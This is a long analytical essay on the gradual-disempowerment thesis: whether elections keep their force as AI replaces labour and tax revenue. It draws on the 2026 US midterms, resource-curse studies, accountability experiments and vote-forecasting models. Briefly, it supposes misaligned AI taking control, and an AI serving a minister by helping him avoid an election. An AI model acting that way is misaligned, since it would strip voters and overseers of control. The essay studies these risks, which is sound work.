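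AI seems to have decided few votes directly. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it did so only in some local races and ballot measures. Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns in a pre-election survey (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The AP Voter Poll may exaggerate the gap, because its figure for living costs includes people who called them "major", while its figure for AI counts only those who called it "crucial". A quarter of the electorate is still a large share for an issue that barely featured in elections a few years ago.

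The election counts against the crudest version of the argument that prosperity satisfies voters. The government lost heavily despite strong headline growth, a rising stock market and low unemployment. But this boom came with inflation, while the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe also includes cheap goods. If AI made necessities cheaper, the main grievance of 2026 would disappear. Mass job losses could create a new one, however. Early in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, they leave the vice president trailing.

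The answers about AI itself are harder to reconcile with the prosperity view. Six in ten voters expected AI to do more harm than good to society at a time when its measured effects on employment were small. The ratification argument assumes that people overlook what they are losing because life is going well, but these voters were worried before most of the losses could have happened. However, "hurt society" is a broad phrase. The Associated Press mentions lost jobs and a financial bubble that could damage retirement savings as possible reasons, and people can fear both without thinking about who will control the state.

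### What the winners promised

The vote count cannot show whether people chose Democrats for cheaper petrol or for tighter control of AI. Judging whether the election could restore any human influence requires looking at the winning party's plans.

Its programme for the first 100 days starts with the cost of living. ABC News reports plans for quick votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and to restore tax credits for private insurance. The plans also include investigations of Trump and his administration. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, wants the party to spend 75 percent of its time on affordability and 25 percent on accountability.

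Democrats are also preparing many bills on AI systems and data-centre development for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress mainly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects strong opposition from the administration, which prefers a hands-off policy.

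Some people read the midterm result as a clear mandate to control AI. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, argues that a majority of voters took a stand against the tech industry and data centres, and chose candidates who promised controls over AI. Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that has published its own AI agenda for the new Congress. Casey Newton's account, which Newsroom America summarises in *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), is closer to the polling. Newton lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as reasons for the Republicans' defeat, and adds anger at the administration's closeness to the AI industry as another powerful reason.

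The ballot measures support Haven better than the congressional vote does, because people can vote on AI infrastructure without also having to choose a party, a health policy and a position on Iran. Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres. These results also give residents some influence, since a company that needs land and electricity from a town still has to win them over. That ability to refuse cooperation is part of what people stand to lose in the scenario.

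But this influence extends only to where data centres are built. Residents who turn one away gain no say over what AI systems do, and Newton points out that AI companies can build in other states or countries. National rules for the most advanced models could do more, by forcing companies to answer to Congress and so indirectly to voters. Hashim predicts that a bill to regulate these models will pass in the first months of 2027. Such rules alone would not keep people's work and taxes important to the state, because a government could inspect every new model for dangerous behaviour while the labour share fell towards zero.

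Democrats will also struggle to pass their proposals. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, four more than the party has. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts expect spending on AI to stay strong in 2027. State and local action may matter sooner. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.

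Haven warns that Democrats may give in to the tech industry. The industry's money and its warnings about growth and national security have often swayed both parties in Congress, and Newton recalls that years of debate about social media after 2016 produced no meaningful federal regulation. Beeton mentions that Democratic votes have already helped pass a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, which could make new data centres easier to power. If prices fell and the new majority then let AI policy drift, voters might reward it for continuing much the same policy as the incumbents they had removed.

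### Candidates who run against AI

Some candidates now campaign against the AI buildout and win. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". The Ohio exit poll by CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed data centres in their community voted for Brown. He also had a big lead among voters who rated the economy badly, so even in this race it is hard to tell how many votes he won because of data centres.

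Newton writes that pro-AI campaign groups and Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, got almost nothing in return. Politicians who read these results will at least conclude that opposing data centres is politically safe.

Hinojosa and Brown are both Democrats, and there is less evidence that Republican candidates are taking the same line. Before the midterms, Axios projected in *Everything converges in 2028* that anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties by the next presidential election, as AI became an issue for the whole economy. That is a forecast by journalists for an audience of chief executives. It is plausible because opposition to data centres reaches well beyond one party's supporters, but Republicans would have to break with a president who has tied himself closely to the industry.

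If only one party produces such candidates, people who oppose AI but dislike that party's policies on taxes or abortion have to decide which they care about more, and many will put AI second. Contested primaries in both parties would let them express a view on AI without switching parties.

People can oppose data centres without opposing the loss of human influence. A governor could block data centres to protect residents from higher electricity bills while continuing to replace state officials with AI systems that run in another state.

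### Would people accept slower growth?

Polls from the weeks before the election show widespread unease about AI. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent hold this view. In a poll covered in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57 percent called AI bad for society, 42 percent called it good, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States. In a separate poll reported by EconoTimes, 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

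*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest. These findings bear most directly on human influence because they concern who decides and what they should be allowed to build.

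These findings do not show how much growth people would give up for more control, because none of them includes the cost of slowing down. A useful question would have to state that cost. For example, if an economy grows by 2 percent a year instead of 3, incomes are about 9 percent lower after ten years. Some of the 64 percent might accept that in return for a say over how companies use AI. Others might change their minds once they saw the figure, or might not believe that slower AI would cost them anything.

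In 2026, voters would have been roughly right to think that slowing AI down would cost them little. Furman's model suggests that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. A town that rejects a data centre gives up even less, since most of the equipment would have come from abroad. If AI produced most of the economy's output and funded people's basic income, voters would give up far more by slowing it down.

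## The view that elections would lose their force whatever voters decided

Voters who chose slower growth would still need a government willing and able to carry out their choice, and some writers on AI doubt they would have one. These writers expect elections to continue but governments to take less notice of the results, because AI would do the work and bring in the revenue that governments now need from people. If they are right, it matters less whether voters reward the boom, because people would lose influence whether or not the incumbents were replaced.

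### Why governments listen to people

Kulveit and colleagues think that the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers encouraged it to build schools and extend political rights. Even as dictatorships, South Korea and Taiwan responded to this need by investing in education and the rule of law, and they became democracies about two generations later.

AI could remove much of this need. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on wages, and the state no longer loses revenue when its people are badly educated. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government control the population with few soldiers or police. Today, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the communities they come from risks a coup. AI systems that draft and interpret laws would also take over decisions that officials and judges now make with some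 discretion.

A government would then lose less by ignoring voters. Suppose it raises 85 of every 100 dollars from its people. If it cancels an election and the people who pay a tenth of that money refuse to pay, it loses 8.5 percent of its revenue. If only 25 dollars came from people, the same revolt would take away 2.5 percent. A general strike would also put less pressure on the government as machines took over the work.

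Politicians who wanted to obey voters could have trouble doing so too. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards might need further AI systems just to understand the decisions of the first ones. A newly elected government would inherit this dependence on AI.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. If AI replaces human labour, the financial reason disappears, and they expect investment in people to fall as a result. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would get no financial return from funding schools.

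A government that doesn't need people's work still needs their votes to win elections, so even on Drago and Laine's account it has a reason to look after them. The dispute is over whether voting can last if voters lack economic and military power. *The Intelligence Curse* takes a historical example from work by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power spread as armies grew. Mass democracy might likewise depend on mass employment and mass armies.

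An example on this scale provides little evidence about timing. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, and claim only that incentives shape societies in the long run. Several elections could take place before incentives had that effect.

### Living on public money

Kulveit and colleagues think that replacing lost wages with public payments would make the political problem worse. A government funded by people's taxes depends on them to be productive and cooperative. Once it hands out the wealth that AI creates, people depend on the government instead. It could raise the payments before an election or withhold them from its critics.

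Oil states show how differently governments can treat people whose taxes they don't need. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

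Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they feel threatened. Omanis got much better public services without having the power to vote their ruler out, so a population's comfort is poor evidence of its influence. Drago and Laine add that AI would make revolts easier to detect and suppress, which would weaken even this motive to share wealth.

However, depending on public money doesn't always make people politically weak. In many democracies pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners have allies among working people, who fund the system and expect to draw on it later. If nearly everyone lived on payments, few workers would be left to strike in support of the rest.

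The form of the payments would matter as well. A government can cut an annual grant in its next budget, but if people owned shares in AI companies outright, the government would have to seize their property to take the income away. Courts could stop it, provided the police still obeyed the courts.

### What happened in oil states

Much of the case for this view rests on a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend little on their citizens' work or taxes. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable.

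Ross had published an influential test of the idea in 2001, with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. In simplified form, the model was:

*democracy score = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × income + b₄ × earlier democracy score + other factors*

The score runs from 0 to 10, and oil means fuel exports as a share of GDP. The variables on the right are measured five years before the score, so the model tests whether oil-dependent countries later became less democratic than their earlier score and income would predict. They did, and depending on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people, had no such effect. That fits the idea that a government's need for workers protects democracy.

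The results support the tax argument less strongly. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17 percent. Oil seems to have worked mostly in other ways, which may include patronage and military spending. The effect was also much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

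Comparisons between countries can mislead because oil producers may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this problem central to their challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, they found the expected pattern in 8, the opposite in 19 and no clear pattern in 26, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

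Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. Until then, a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. According to one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

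From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers. Many oil states did become more democratic in these years, so Haber and Menaldo saw no resource curse when they looked at each one separately, but the rest of the world was moving towards democracy much faster.

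The average effect is modest, and its size depends on the assumed date of the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause.

If they are right about the cause, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. Oil had little effect on politics while foreign companies kept the money, and a large effect after governments took it. A government that taxed AI companies lightly would still need its citizens' taxes. It might become dependent on the companies, or they might become dependent on it. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) warns that the AI boom could create a new class of business elites who kowtow to those in power.

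The oil evidence also has a serious gap, because it shows that oil helps autocrats survive, while the AI scenario is mainly about countries that are already democracies. Andersen and Ross mention that other studies find no average effect of oil on existing democracies. This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI revenue would make elections in the United States or Europe lose their force.

### What Norway shows

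Norway is the standard example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil revenue for the public, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service, little corruption and a press that scrutinized the government. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

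Norway therefore shows that a democracy can receive a huge windfall and keep control of it. But the Norwegian state gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes, and staff its army, courts and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that no longer needs its citizens for any of this.

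Most rich countries are a long way from that point. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If all other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to grow to 3.3 times their current level to reach Norway's share of 30 percent, and to 23 times to reach Saudi Arabia's 75 percent. If other revenue fell by half because people earned less, they would have to grow to about 1.6 times and 11.5 times their current level. Even then, some of the corporate tax would still depend on the public, because companies that sell to consumers need people with money to spend.

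Drago and Laine give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to run the army and the administration, and they have to plan for the day when the oil runs out. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its economy partly for that reason. A government that relied on AI revenue would have neither constraint. Nobody has observed such a government, and the oil studies cannot show how it would behave.

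### Do people watch windfalls less closely?

Part of the argument about taxes is that paying them makes people care how the government spends money. If so, people who pay none might stop paying attention, and politicians would have less to fear from an election. Researchers have tested this with experiments.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, studied 1,863 people in a district of Central Java, Indonesia, that depends heavily on central government money. One group paid a simulated tax and learned how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls. Paler then used a survey and a postcard campaign to measure whether people would act on their views. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to take action against the incumbent.

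Some participants also received information about how the district spent its money. Among them, people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused funds as people in the tax group, even though the windfall group had been less inclined to look for such information. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a reanalysis of Paler's data reproduced seven of eight claims.

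de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, found no difference at all in Ghana and Uganda. They told representative samples of citizens about money that the government was due to receive, and varied at random whether it came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The amount stayed the same. Participants could then sign an anti-corruption petition, send a text message in support or donate to groups that campaign for good government. More than half signed and roughly half donated, whatever the source of the money. More than 500 members of parliament answered similar questions, and they saw little difference between the three sources either.

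The contrast with Indonesia may come from how the experiments presented taxes. Paler's participants acted out paying them, while people in Ghana and Uganda only heard about taxes they would pay in future. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, also suggests that people may not notice how much value-added tax they pay because it is hidden in prices, and that many people feel oil and aid money belongs to them anyway.

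So people who lived on AI-funded payments would probably still object to corruption and waste, though they might need auditors and journalists to point them out. A government could make people less aware of both by publishing less. These experiments measure only whether people demand accountability, so they can't show whether a government that no longer needed its citizens would give in. The evidence from members of parliament comes closest to answering that, but those members work in countries that still depend on taxes.

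### What a majority could still do

As long as elections decide who makes the laws, a large majority can vote to protect its own position. It could tax AI profits, give every citizen shares in AI companies, require human officials to make certain decisions and keep the police under human command. The American midterms of 2026 showed that voters can take control of Congress away from a governing party during an AI boom.

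Voters would also have time to act, if most forecasters are right. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 55 percent of adults to be in the workforce in 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. The United States will hold six presidential elections before then, and during each one the government would still need a large part of the population to work and pay taxes.

*The Intelligence Curse* warns that institutional reforms alone would not be stable, because the incentive to undo them would remain. Drago and Laine also want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. It is hard to say what that technology would be if AI could do every job better and more cheaply. Some laws would also be much easier to undo than others. Parliament can lower a tax quickly, but taking shares away from millions of owners would cause an uproar.

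*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the more basic objection that income doesn't have to go to AI systems when wages disappear. It goes to the people who own the capital. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and redistribute it. The likely danger is therefore that a few people would hold most of the wealth and power. On this view, unless the AI systems had the wrong goals, it is far less likely that all humans, including the heads of governments and AI companies, would lose control.

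This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but ordinary people's votes would count for just as little if power passed to a few dozen people instead of to machines. If the main danger is concentrated power, though, it matters more to spread ownership and keep the police and army independent of any small group than to keep AI out of government.

The same essay expects people to deal with the problems as they appear. A sudden seizure of power might leave no time to respond, but people would have years to study a gradual loss of influence, with powerful AI to help them. This seems right for losses that people notice, such as a cut in their basic income, but it is less convincing for losses hidden by economic growth. The essay itself says the response could fail if people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger and start to treat warnings from others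 as an attack on their status.

### The case for letting AI decide

If an AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably pursues the goals it should, politicians may serve voters better by asking it which laws to pass. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, once AI systems are far more capable than people, insisting that people make the decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old make them.

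Delegation could even make elections more effective. The essay suggests that everyone could have an AI system representing their political interests. A voter who would never read a 900-page bill could ask the system how the bill would affect her rent, who had lobbied for it and whether it matched what her representative had promised. If millions of people monitored the government this way, politicians would find it harder to hide things in complicated laws. AI officials might also carry out a new government's programme more faithfully than a civil service that disliked it.

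The effect on voters depends largely on whose goals the AI is aligned with. A system that perfectly serves a minister will help the minister do what voters want, but it will also help the minister avoid an election, which a human official might have refused to do. Personal AI advisers could tell people exactly how the government was ignoring them, but this wouldn't give the government any reason to stop.

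The case for delegation is strongest where people can still take the authority back. A parliament could let AI systems run the tax office for five years, have independent auditors check the results against the law, and let the arrangement expire unless parliament renewed it. Voters would get better administration and keep the power to end the arrangement. That power would be much less useful if the tax office could no longer function without AI.

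### Whether a later vote could reverse the loss

A majority might decide it has given up too much influence and elect a government that agrees. If AI systems run hospitals, courts and the electricity supply, switching them off would hurt those same voters. The government would do better to keep the systems and put people back in charge of them, but it would need people who understood the work.

Those people might be hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill as soon as AI looks likely to replace it, so the skill can start to disappear before the AI is ready. A tax office with 1,000 inspectors that stopped hiring and lost a tenth of its remaining inspectors each year would have 349 after ten years. If a new government then trained 100 inspectors a year and nobody else left, the office would have 749 at the end of a four-year term and would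 take seven years in total to get back above 1,000. Keeping a few hundred practising inspectors throughout would be much cheaper than rebuilding the office later.

Competition between countries could discourage a reversal even where the skills survived, because a country that went back to human decisions in defence or industry might fall behind others that did not. Drago and Laine think this could even stop a country from funding a basic income out of taxes on AI companies, since rivals could spend the money on more AI. Greater wealth wouldn't necessarily ease the pressure. They point out that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply even though the world is richer than ever.

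*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gains 5. A state that breaks the agreement gains an extra 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year, because the other state starts racing too. Restraint is worthwhile as long as each state values next year at least half as much as this one.

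But if a single year of racing would give one side a permanent lead, the other could no longer punish it for racing, and neither could safely trust the other. Restraint also requires each state to see what the other is doing. AI might help with that, but *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will replace workers before it delivers much better tools for cooperation.

Finally, voters can choose a reversal only if somebody offers one. A party that proposed it would be asking people to accept slower growth and worse services immediately in return for influence they might not notice for years. If the main parties all judged this a losing platform, elections would decide only who carried out the existing policy. Proportional voting systems would make it easier for a new party to offer the reversal, because a tenth of the vote can be enough to win seats and bargain over a coalition. In countries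 that allow referendums, campaigners could put the question to voters without any party's support.

Even a party that won on such a platform would need to stay in office long enough to carry it out. In the tax office example, the party would face re-election after four years. By then voters would have paid for the training, but the office would still have only three-quarters of the inspectors it needed. The party's opponents could promise to cancel the programme and use the savings to cut taxes.

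## Growth, prices, jobs and share prices: which of them move votes

In most booms, GDP, pay, employment and share prices rise together, so it hardly matters which of them voters reward. In the AI scenario, GDP and share prices rise while pay and employment fall, so whether voters reward or punish the government would depend on which of these measures they judge it by.

### Output or income

Two long-running models of US presidential elections make different choices. The Yale economist Ray Fair, who published the first version of his equation in 1978, uses GDP. His three economic variables are the growth of real GDP per head in the first three quarters of the election year (G), average inflation over the 15 quarters before the election (P), and the number of those quarters in which GDP per head grew at an annual rate above 3.2 percent (Z). PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives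 the coefficients from 2018:

*V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z) + 3.25 WAR + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR*

V is the Democratic share of the vote for the two main parties. I is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so growth helps whichever party is in office. DPER gives a bonus to a president who runs again, DUR penalises a party that has held the White House for two terms or more, and WAR marks three elections around the world wars. For a Democratic president seeking a second term in peacetime, the equation reduces to this:

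*incumbent share = 50.5 + 0.673 × G − 0.721 × P + 0.792 × Z*

Douglas Hibbs uses real disposable income instead, meaning household income after taxes and transfers, adjusted for inflation. Hibbs (2007), in *The Economy, the War in Iraq and the 2004 Presidential Election*, estimates what he calls the "Bread and Peace" model from the 14 elections between 1952 and 2004:

*incumbent share = 46.2 + 3.61 × income growth − 0.307 × war deaths*

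Income growth is the average annual growth of real disposable income per head over the term. Recent quarters count for more, but each quarter still has about 70 percent as much weight as the quarter one year later. War deaths are the number of American soldiers killed, in thousands, in wars that the United States entered by choice and without a formal declaration, such as Korea and Vietnam.

Suppose a Democratic president seeks re-election in peacetime after a term in which GDP grew by 5 percent a year, inflation was 2 percent and the population stayed the same. Real income fell by 0.7 percent a year, both for a typical household and on average per head. The income that households didn't receive could have gone to foreign shareholders, or companies could have kept it to build more data centres. All 15 quarters count as strong in Fair's equation, so it gives the president 50.5 + 3.4 − 1.4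 + 11.9 = 64.3 percent. Hibbs's equation gives 46.2 − 2.5 = 43.7 percent. The first result would be the biggest landslide since at least 1952, and the second would be a worse defeat than Jimmy Carter's in 1980.

The gap shrinks if the divergence starts only in the election year. The second row of the table assumes that before the election year GDP growth never passed 3.2 percent and income per head grew by 1.5 percent a year.

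| Predicted share for the incumbent | Fair | Hibbs |
|---|---|---|
| GDP up 5%, average income down 0.7%, whole term | 64.3% | 43.7% |
| The same, but only in the election year | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| GDP up 5%, average income up 5%, typical household down 0.7%, whole term | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The last row matters because Hibbs uses average income, which can rise while most people get poorer. If nine households have $60,000 each and a tenth has $460,000, a 0.7 percent loss for the nine and an 11.7 percent gain for the tenth raise the average by 5 percent. Hibbs's equation predicts the same landslide as Fair's, although nine in ten households are worse off. A government watching average disposable income could tell if a boom's gains never reached households, but not if they reached only a few of them.

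### Which model has done better

Fair's model was off by only 0.2 points in 2024. Its final forecast was 49.5 percent for the Democrats, and they got 49.3. Growth helped them but inflation hurt them, and Fair thinks they would probably have won if inflation had been much lower. Some earlier forecasts were much less accurate. Conversable Economist (2016) reports a spring 2016 forecast of 45.0 percent for the Democrats, six points less than Hillary Clinton received. In 2020 the model overestimated Donald Trump's share by 3.4 points. Fair puts the standard error at about three points, so a forecast can get the winner wrong in any close election.

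Hibbs's model has also failed. Hibbs (2012), in *Obama's Reelection Prospects under "Bread and Peace" Voting*, claimed that income growth and war deaths are the only outside variables that systematically affect the presidential vote. His model gave Barack Obama 47.2 percent that year, according to Reason's *"Bread and Peace" Model Predicts Obama Loss* (2012), but Obama got 52.0. Angry Bear's *The 2016 election economy* (2016) reports that Hibbs published no forecast in 2016, but PollyVote's update of his model gave Clinton 53.9 percent, nearly three points too many.

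The pandemic makes it hard to test the model on the 2024 election. The government sent out large relief payments in March 2021, just before the start of the period over which Hibbs measures growth. Disposable income then fell at an annual rate of around 30 percent in the next quarter because the payments had stopped. Under Hibbs's weights, that quarter alone would lower the predicted Democratic share in 2024 by more than four points. Voters had received the money and spent it, and they seem unlikely to have blamed Joe Biden three and a half years later for the end of the payments. A basic income funded by AI could distort the measure in the same way if its size changed abruptly.

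For the elections from 1952 to 2004, Hibbs reports an average error of 1.5 points for his own model and 1.9 for a recent version of Fair's. He is not a neutral judge (a journal rejected the paper as "unnecessarily acerbic"), but even his figures differ by only 0.4 points. Output and income mostly grew together in those years, so these elections provide little evidence for choosing between the two models.

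Hibbs also objects that Fair kept adding and redefining variables after surprising results, which makes a good fit to past elections less impressive. Fair replies, in effect, that since 1992 he has only re-estimated the equation. But Hibbs lists one later change: in 1996 Fair raised the threshold for a strong quarter from 2.9 to 3.2 percent. Even a change that small can matter when there are so few elections to learn from.

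The 2026 midterms were a better test, because GDP was growing much faster than household income. In the last days before the vote, Fair's model gave the Democrats only a 60 percent chance of taking the House, since growth outweighed inflation (Economist Writing Every Day, *Midterms*, 2026). A model by the political scientist Seth Masket, which uses real disposable income, had been much closer in May. Income had grown by just 0.4 percent in a year, and Masket predicted that the Democrats would gain 46 seats, which is about how many they gained (Political Wire, *Economic Fundamentals Point to Big Blue Wave*, 2026). In February, a model by Lewis-Beck and Tien that also uses disposable income had forecast a Republican loss of 49 seats (Center for Political Studies, 2026).

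This looks like a clear win for income over GDP, but both of the successful models also include the president's approval rating, and Fair's does not. Masket's newsletter, smotus (2026), gives the formula:

*seat change = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × seats held*

With approval at 39 percent and 218 seats to defend, the president's party loses about 45 seats. If income had grown by 3 percent, the predicted loss would have been 31. So weak income growth accounts for roughly a third of the prediction, and some of Masket's success comes from knowing that the president was unpopular. (Low approval may itself partly reflect weak incomes, and the formula cannot separate the two.)

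Other work also suggests that income growth counts for more than GDP growth, point for point. Bartels (2007), in *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability*, finds that each point of real income growth in the election year adds 3.6 points to the incumbent party's margin, or about 1.8 points to its vote share. Fair's coefficient on election-year GDP growth is 0.67, although strong growth earns extra. The Political Economy Model, another forecasting equation, which includes presidential popularity, has a similar coefficient of 0.78 on output growth (*The Political Economy Model Presidential Forecast for 2024*, 2024).

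Bartels disagrees with Hibbs about how long voters remember. He estimates that income growth in the third year of a term counts perhaps half as much as growth in the fourth, and that growth in the second year does not count at all. If he is right, a government that distributed AI revenue would gain most by raising the payments shortly before an election. Richard Nixon did something like this in 1972, when his administration adjusted when increases in Social Security benefits and payroll taxes took effect.

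### Ireland, where GDP stopped describing the country

Ireland has had a wide gap between output and household income for years. Multinational companies, many of them American, book a large part of their profits there. If one of them moves a patent to its Irish subsidiary, the income from the patent counts as Irish output, even if nobody in Ireland does any extra work. In July 2016 the Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, largely because a few multinationals had moved such assets into the country.

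Economists normally exclude foreign-owned profits by using gross national income, but in Ireland that figure was misleading too. Some companies had moved their headquarters to Ireland, and the profits they did not pay out counted as Irish even if nearly all their shareholders lived elsewhere. Gross national income also does not deduct the cost of assets wearing out or losing value, and in Ireland those assets include many patents and leased aircraft that belong to foreign investors.

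In 2017 the statistics office therefore introduced modified gross national income, or GNI*, which subtracts these items. For 2016, GNI* was about €190 billion, while GDP was about €275 billion. GNI* still includes the profits of Irish companies, so it does not measure household income, but it is much closer than GDP to what residents could spend or tax. A country that hosted the legal owners of AI models could need a similar correction.

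Fine Gael, which governed Ireland with Labour, campaigned in the February 2016 election on the slogan "Let's keep the recovery going". Reported growth was around 7 percent, among the fastest in Europe, and unemployment had fallen from about 15 percent in 2012 to below 9 percent. Fine Gael's share of the vote fell from 36.1 to 25.5 percent and Labour's from 19.4 to 6.6 percent, a combined loss of 23 points.

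The 26 percent growth figure was published five months after the election, so it could not have influenced the vote. Household incomes were also recovering by then, though many families had not made up what they lost in the banking crash and the years of tax rises and spending cuts that followed. Both parties had also done unusually well in 2011, when voters were punishing Fianna Fáil for the crash, and some of those voters would probably have returned to Fianna Fáil anyway. The Irish result shows that a government can do very badly despite excellent growth and falling unemployment, but it does not show that the gap between GDP and income was the reason.

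Fine Gael also stayed in office. It was still the largest party, and it formed a minority government with independents while Fianna Fáil agreed not to bring it down. Labour, the smaller partner, went into opposition with seven seats.

### Would cheaper goods win votes?

In Fair's model, inflation hurt the Democrats in 2024 even though it had fallen far from its peak. The model averages inflation over nearly the whole term, so an early rise still counts against a government that later brings inflation down. Average inflation of 4.5 percent instead of 2 percent lowers the incumbent party's vote share by 1.8 percentage points.

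Stantcheva (2024), in *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans in December 2023 and January 2024 on how rising prices affected them. One survey offered fixed answers, and a smaller one let people reply in their own words. Their main complaint was that pay doesn't keep up, and 81 percent thought that prices rise faster than wages. According to official figures, real median weekly earnings had risen 2.2 percent over the previous year. But the losses of 2021 had been larger, and the median was still about 1 percent lower than three years before, so people who felt poorer had some basis for it.

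Respondents also explained pay and prices differently. Forty-eight percent had received a raise. Twenty percent of all respondents attributed their raise mainly to their own performance, only 9 percent attributed it mainly to inflation, and the other recipients credited a mixture. When Stantcheva asked an open question about what caused high inflation, the most common answer was President Biden and his administration, followed by corporate greed. *People's Understanding of Inflation* (Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva, 2024) also finds that government actions are among the main causes people name. Harvard Gazette's *Two studies explore Americans' perception of inflation* (2024) reports that more than 75 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats blamed the government.

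A government can therefore lose votes even when nobody is worse off. Suppose a nurse's pay and living costs both rise by 6 percent. If she thinks she earned the raise through good work and the government caused the price increases, she will feel cheated of the raise. About a third of Stantcheva's respondents said they would be less satisfied with their job if their pay rose only as fast as prices.

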